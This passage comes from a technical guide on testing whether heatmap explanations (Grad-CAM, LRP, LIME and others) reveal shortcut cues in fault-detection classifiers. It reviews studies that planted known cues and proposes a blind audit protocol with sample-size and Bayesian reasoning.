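Altering the signal can show that a heatmap marks something the classifier uses. It cannot show whether the heatmap would have exposed a shortcut, because nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a real classifier has. An auditor can find out by creating one on purpose:

1. Add a known cue, such as a quiet tone, to the training recordings of one class, and train a network on them.
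2. Add the cue to some test recordings and remove it from others, to confirm that the network's decisions depend on it.
3. Compute the heatmaps and check whether they show the cue.

Step 2 is necessary because a network may not use every cue in its data. If it ignores the tone, a heatmap that does not mark the tone is correct. The test also needs a control network that does not rely on the cue, because if the heatmaps mark the tone for both networks, an engineer cannot use them to tell the two apart. The test therefore measures the rate of misses, where the heatmap fails to mark a cue the network uses, and the rate of false alarms, where it marks a cue the network does not use.

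### Clipped sine sweeps

In 2022, Mey and Neufeld built artificial vibration signals with a known difference between two classes. Each signal contained a sine whose frequency rose steadily, like the vibration of a motor speeding up, and two tones at higher, constant frequencies. In one class, they clipped the rising sine at ±0.7, which flattened its peaks. The two tones were the same in both classes, so they gave no information about the label.

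Clipping adds tones at multiples of the sine's frequency. For a sine of amplitude 1, the strongest of these is at three times the sine's frequency, with an amplitude of about 0.11. A good heatmap would highlight the added tones and give low values to the steady ones.

The networks classified every test signal correctly. For clipped signals, the Grad-CAM heatmap marked the relevant features, as it should. For unclipped signals, it marked areas that seemed to contain nothing relevant, especially above the steady tones. LRP marked the steady tones in both classes. A version of LIME that swaps frequency bands between the classes marked the right region, but only as a broad band for the whole dataset. No method marked only the relevant features and also explained individual signals.

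Grad-CAM may be right to mark the empty areas, because the network may recognise an unclipped signal by the absence of the added tones. Or the marks may be an error caused by Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, which can occur in networks of this design. Adding weak tones to the marked areas would help to distinguish these explanations. If the score for "unclipped" fell sharply, the first would be more likely.

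The heatmaps from a real motor were similarly odd. For the balanced motor, Grad-CAM marked only a small area near 2,000 Hz, at the upper edge of the frequency range. The LIME variant also gave those frequencies high importance, so the network may actually use them. Because they are far above the once-per-turn vibration that an imbalance causes, an auditor should add them to the list of possible spurious cues.

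The steady tones tested only for false alarms, because they did not help the network distinguish the classes. To test for misses, an experimenter would have to add a steady tone to only one class.

### Larger benchmarks and their weakness

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets from ten layouts and seven kinds of random signal. Most samples had 50 channels and 50 time steps. Within a known region, the researchers raised the values for one class and lowered them for the other. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

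The attribution methods often found the right time steps but marked almost every channel at those steps. On a machine with several sensors, such a heatmap would show when something happened but not which sensor recorded it. The maps improved when the researchers scored each time step by masking it, then scored the channels only within the important steps. They also improved when an ordinary convolutional network received the whole sample as a picture. The second improvement is mildly encouraging for spectrogram classifiers, but the researchers did not test Grad-CAM.

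The benchmark also included a deletion test. The researchers replaced the values each method marked as important with new ones from the same random process, which kept the altered data similar to what the network was trained on. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy were the worst at locating the informative values. Baer and colleagues later found a similarly weak relation between a method's deletion score and how well it located informative values.

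In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) objected that this kind of data is too easy. They generated three datasets with the same method and tested a ridge classifier on them, which computes a weighted sum of all the values and ignores their order in time. It classified all three perfectly, while a neural network scored between 82% and 100%.

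The informative region in these benchmarks contained 100 values. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the region is one unit higher in one class and one unit lower in the other. The region's average then differs by 2 between the classes, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a simple average can tell them apart. Such an easy test reveals little about heatmaps of repeated impacts, whose timing changes from one recording to the next. Serramazza and colleagues recommend against using these benchmarks for time series.

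They scored maps from dCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM for signals with several channels, by the area under the precision–recall curve. The maps scored 0.63, 0.35 and 0.06 on the three datasets, compared with 0.05 for a random map. On the third dataset, the network had 82% accuracy and so must have used the informative region, yet its map was barely better than random.

Artificial data can also contain cues that the experimenter did not intend. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes software that adds a known pattern to a background signal and records its position, so that a program can score heatmaps. Baer warns that the generating process may make the classes differ in other ways, and that a network may use those differences instead of the planted pattern.

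Rescaling is one way this could happen. Suppose a program adds a tone of amplitude 1 to the signals of one class, whose background has a variance of 1, and then rescales every signal to the same variance. The tone adds 0.5 to the variance, so rescaling multiplies the background by √(1/1.5), or 0.82. A network could recognise the class by its quieter background and ignore the tone. A heatmap that did not highlight the tone would then be correct, but the experimenter would count it as a miss. The experimenter could catch this mistake by testing the network on signals with a quieter background and no tone.

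### A spike at one fixed point

In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in real signals from 40 public two-class datasets, including heart traces, sensor readings and human movements. They added a spike at the first time point of every training signal in one class, and left the other class and the test data unchanged. On one movement dataset, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly affected the networks on 24 of the 40 datasets.

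For those 24, the researchers computed a shortcut score from the gradients of the training error E with respect to the input. For a class with n signals, they averaged the gradient at each time point t and took the absolute value:

δ(t) = | (1/n) · Σ_i ∂E/∂x_i(t) |

score = max_t δ(t) / Σ_t δ(t)

A high score means a single point dominates. With a threshold of 0.15, the method flagged the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 datasets. It flagged no class in networks trained on the clean versions. In networks trained with the spike, it also flagged the unaltered class in four of the 24 datasets.

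The highest clean score was 0.146, just below the threshold of 0.15, and came from a dataset whose signals have only 24 points. If the gradients are equal at all T points, the score is 1/T, so shorter signals have a higher baseline. The threshold is 3.6 times this baseline for signals of 24 points and 135 times for signals of 900 points, so an auditor would need to set it separately for each signal length.

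This score uses raw input gradients, so its results don't directly apply to Grad-CAM. It also depends on the cue being in the same place in every recording. Mains hum has a different phase in each recording, so the gradient at a given moment may be positive in one and negative in the next, and the gradients cancel when averaged. Computing the score on spectrum magnitudes would avoid this, because hum always has the same frequency.

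### Coughs at random places

The planted cue can appear at a different place in each recording, because each heatmap explains a single recording. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added coughs at random moments to recordings of happy speech and trained a network to recognise emotions. Its AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which indicates that it had learned to use the coughs.

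Their attribution method cuts a recording into 100-millisecond pieces and creates about 3,000 versions with different pieces masked. It then fits a random forest to predict the network's output from which pieces are masked, and takes the forest's weighting of each piece as that piece's importance. On average, the method ranked a piece with a cough above one without 92% of the time.

The control was less reassuring because, in the example that Bolaños and colleagues show, a network trained without added coughs also gave the cough some importance. They suggest that the sound affected the network's score because it was unfamiliar, as the training data contained very few coughs. An engineer who saw only that curve might conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. A better control would be trained on data in which coughs were equally common in every emotion, so that they were familiar but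 did not help predict the emotion.

In the same paper, a network counted the kicks in a sequence of drum hits. The researchers first treated the whole of each kick as the region a heatmap should highlight. When they used only the first quarter of a second of each kick, which holds most of the energy, the best method's score rose to almost 1. The ringing after a bearing impact fades in a similar way, so an auditor should score a heatmap of the waveform against the loud start of each impact.

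### Viewers who do not know the cue

In the experiments so far, the people judging the maps knew what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the judges do not know. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis and identified dog breeds. As cues, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

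A spurious score was used to confirm that a network relied on a cue. The test added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class. The score was the fraction of these images that then switched to that class. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every cue counted as clean.

They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity. On the paper's scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The three measures were:

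- **Known cue.** The shortcut network's map of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **False alarm.** The shortcut network's map of an image with the cue, compared with the clean network's map of the same image. A high value is bad.
- **Cause for concern.** The two networks' maps of an image without the cue. A high value means that a viewer who never sees the cue gets no warning.

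The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Cue and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
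| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps showed the tag reasonably well but hardly showed the blur. The size of this gap is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur comparison. Adebayo and colleagues mention that an earlier study by Zhou and others also found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are not visible.

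The maps gave false alarms even for the tag. The clean network did not use the tag, but its maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map for a shortcut. A map can therefore assign importance to a conspicuous object that has little effect on the decision.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. They are low for three of the four methods, so the two networks' maps differed even on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps give no reliable warning. The values alone cannot show whether this conclusion is right, because the maps of two clean networks with different random starting points might differ just as much.

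Their experiment with 200 people is more direct. Participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
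|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw heatmaps were more hesitant about the shortcut network than people who saw only its predictions, but they did not reject it. Knowing about possible cues did not change their median rating. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw concept scores, which measure sensitivity to a feature someone has named, rejected the network. Vibration engineers reading heatmaps of their own machines might do better, but that would need testing.

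Adebayo and colleagues advise checking for a suspected cue by using inputs that contain it and computing heatmaps for the class it occurs with. For example, if hum occurs only in healthy recordings, the auditor should compute maps of the "healthy" score for recordings with hum. Maps of the "fault" score for faulty recordings would never show it. This advice helps only with cues the auditor already suspects.

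The study did not include Grad-CAM and used only images. The researchers say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain the information even if people cannot see it. They first criticised the similarity measures. On a simple task, pure noise used in place of the heatmaps scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, almost as high as the 1.000 of an ideal heatmap.

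They proposed replacing the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts whether a heatmap came from a shortcut network or a clean one. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind. They trained the second classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Planted cue | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D scenes |
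|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 79.9% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% |

The method worked even for noise over the whole image, which has no particular location. On the 3D scenes, it was also at least 98% accurate for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues note that these heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

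This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a heatmap, but it only partly solves the problem of the unknown cue. The second classifier learned from networks with the same planted cue as the test networks. An auditor who could train it on the right cue would already know to test for that cue. The heatmaps also came from Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM maps have far fewer independent values, so they may contain fewer such traces.

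A program called SpRAy groups similar heatmaps without needing examples of a known shortcut, and an engineer then examines each group for a suspicious strategy. It automates what the SKF researchers did when they found groups of heatmaps that matched sensor positions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy on images with planted cues and found that it struggled when the features were complex or some groups were very small. Small groups matter in a fault audit because the few recordings that break the link between a cue and the label are the ones that reveal the shortcut.

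### A corner mark that Grad-CAM did show

Grad-CAM itself has passed a test with an easy cue. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes written largely by an AI model, trained a small network to distinguish cats from cars with 300 photographs of each. A second network was trained on the same photographs, but every car photograph had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner. Birchfield then counted how often the warmest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on that square.

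| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Warmest point in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unmarked | 86.5% | Not given |
| Control | Marked | 83.5% | 0% |
| Trained with the mark | Unmarked | 63.0% | 92% |
| Trained with the mark | Marked | 98.0% | 100% |

The accuracies confirm that the second network depended on the white square and that the control did not. The square covers only 2.4% of the picture, so chance cannot explain the results. The control also shows that Grad-CAM did not highlight the square merely because it was conspicuous.

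The 92% for unmarked images is surprising, since the corner contains nothing unusual. Birchfield treats it as a strength because the heatmap highlighted the shortcut's location even when the cue was absent. The network may have learned to classify a picture as a cat when the corner has no mark. If Grad-CAM behaved the same way on spectrograms, a warm area with nothing in it would be a reason to look for a cue in other recordings. Mey and Neufeld's unclipped signals produced similar warm areas, but with no planted shortcut to explain them.

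A test with one small network and one bright mark in a fixed place is limited evidence that Grad-CAM can be trusted on machine data. The notes include an exercise to make the mark smaller or greyer, but no results from it. In Buck and colleagues' study of machine sounds, Grad-CAM's accuracy varied so much between machines that success on one kind of data cannot replace a test on another.

### A blind test for fault data

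An auditor can run the same kind of test on the recordings, network design and heatmap settings of the real audit. Planting the cues in real recordings avoids the main objection to artificial data. Three cues cover a useful range, from one with an exact location to one with none:

| Cue | How to plant it | What a faithful heatmap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Faint tone | Add a sine at a fixed frequency with 1% of the recording's power | A warm stripe at that frequency |
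| Gain change | Multiply the recording by 1.12, which makes it 1 decibel louder | Importance spread over the whole picture |
| Sensor filter | Raise the level gradually, from 0 decibels at the lowest frequency to 1 decibel at the highest | Weak importance over a broad range |

A tone with 1% of the signal's power is faint in the waveform but not in a spectrogram. If the rest of the power is spread evenly over all frequencies and the spectrogram uses a 256-sample Hann window, the tone raises the average energy in its frequency bin by about 85%, or 2.7 decibels. The auditor should place some tones outside the resonance band and some inside it, where a reader might mistake the stripe for the ringing of a damaged bearing.

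The gain change and the sensor filter imitate the characteristic way an assembly alters a recording without creating a bright spot. The auditor can drop the gain change if the program rescales every spectrogram to the same range, because rescaling removes it.

To train a shortcut network, the auditor plants one cue in all the faulty training recordings. For a control network, the auditor plants each of the three cues in a random half of the recordings of each class. The cues then appear in the control's training data but don't help it predict the class, which avoids the false alarm caused by unfamiliar coughs. The training and test recordings should come from different bearings.

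The spurious score adapts easily. The auditor takes healthy test recordings without the cue, keeps those that the network classifies as healthy, and adds the cue:

S = (number that change to "faulty") / (number classified as healthy before)

If the network classifies 190 recordings as healthy and adding the tone changes the classification of 175 of them, S is 0.92. The auditor can borrow the limits of 0.85 for shortcut networks and 0.1 for controls. A network with S between these limits relies on the cue for only some of its decisions, and its results belong in a separate group. If S stays low, the cue was probably too weak or the fault signature too easy to learn. For example, a 1-decibel gain change may be too weak if the bearings' loudness already varies by several decibels. The auditor then has to strengthen the cue and retrain the network.

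The reading should be blind:

1. One person plants the cues, trains the networks and gives each a random number.
2. A second person receives the heatmaps with the original recording history, as in a real audit, but does not know which cues exist or how many networks have one.
3. For each network, the reader writes down whether it relies on a spurious cue, what the cue is and which part of the heatmap shows it.
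4. The reader then receives the list of three cues and judges all the networks again, in a new order.
5. Only then does the first person reveal the answers.

The first reading measures how well the heatmaps expose an unknown cue, and the second measures how well they confirm a suspected one. A detection should count only if the reader names the right cue. Otherwise, a reader who pointed to the resonance band in a network that relied on gain would get credit for a wrong explanation. A reader who suspects every network would detect all the shortcuts, but the controls would reveal this bias because the reader would also raise a false alarm for each one.

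### How many networks the test needs

A perfect result on a small test leaves considerable room for misses. Suppose the reader detects the faint tone in 20 of 20 shortcut networks. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of 20 detections in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The heatmaps could therefore still miss the tone in up to about 14% of such networks. With two misses in 20, this upper limit rises to about 28%. Bringing it below 5% would require 59 detections out of 59.

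Each trial needs a separately trained network. Twenty heatmaps from one network count as only one trial because they all come from the same filters and weights. The networks should differ in their random starting points and, where there are enough bearings, in which bearings they train on. With 20 shortcut networks for each cue and 20 controls, the test needs 80 networks. Training that many is practical for a design like the smaller SKF network but could take a lot of computing time for a large one.

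The two error rates determine how much a heatmap should change an engineer's opinion. Suppose the engineer starts with a 20% suspicion that a classifier relies on a tone. In the blind test, the reader flagged 90% of the networks with that shortcut and 10% of the controls. If the reader finds nothing in the real classifier's heatmaps, the suspicion falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

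If the reader flags the tone, the suspicion rises to 69%. Now suppose the reader flagged gain in 10% of the networks that relied on it and in 10% of the controls. A heatmap with no sign of gain then leaves the suspicion unchanged at 20%, so the engineer has to test for gain by changing the loudness of the recordings.

These rates apply only to cues as strong as those the auditor planted, so the test is more useful when run at several strengths. For example, the networks might start to rely on a tone at 0.3% of the recording's power, while the reader detects it in the heatmaps only from 2%. The networks could then use a tone between those two levels as a shortcut, and the reader would probably miss it.
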